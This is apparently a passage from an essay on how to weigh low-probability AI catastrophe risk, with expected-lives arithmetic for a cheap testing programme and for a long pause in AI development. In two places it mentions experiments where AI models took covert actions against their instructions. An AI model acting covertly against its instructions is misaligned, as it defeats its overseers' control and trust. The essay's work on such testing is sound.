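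Another commenter on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* gives a better reason to treat AI differently. Unlike supernatural claims, advanced AI doesn't conflict with known physics, and companies are spending vast sums to build it. This commenter starts from a 25% chance of such AI within a century, or 2.5% per decade, and divides by five to be cautious. The resulting 0.5% per decade still seems worth worrying about.

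The objection does show that Hale can't give a claim a 1% probability merely because clever people believe it and he can't refute it. At most 100 incompatible claims can each have a probability of 1%, and the world contains far more than 100 strange beliefs. He needs positive evidence for the number. For AI he has some, such as the speed of recent progress and experiments in which models took covert actions against their instructions. A risk of 1%, or even 0.12%, is also far larger than any probability a mugger could expect you to give his claim.

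Another critic in the same discussion accepts a 1% risk for the sake of argument and still doesn't want to spend more on AI safety. He says that companies, universities and governments already take the risk seriously, and that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. The first point is reasonable for a donor deciding where an extra dollar would do the most good. The second is weaker now that researchers can test AI agents for covert behaviour.

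How much the exact probability matters depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a testing programme would reduce the risk by one hundredth of its size. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, and we leave out future generations, the programme would save about 14 million expected lives at Hale's 17%, 800,000 at Lund's 1% and 96,000 at the sceptics' 0.12%. At one in a million it would save 80. Hale, Lund and the sceptics could all support a cheap programme without settling their disagreement.

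They couldn't all support a long pause in AI development. If a pause reduced the risk by a tenth but caused 50 million deaths by delaying medical research, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 6.25%. Hale would favour the pause whether he put the risk at 20% or 17%, while Lund would oppose it. Hale would also favour it if he adopted the plain average of the two camps' forecasts, 10%, but he would oppose it if he adopted their geometric mean, 1.7%.
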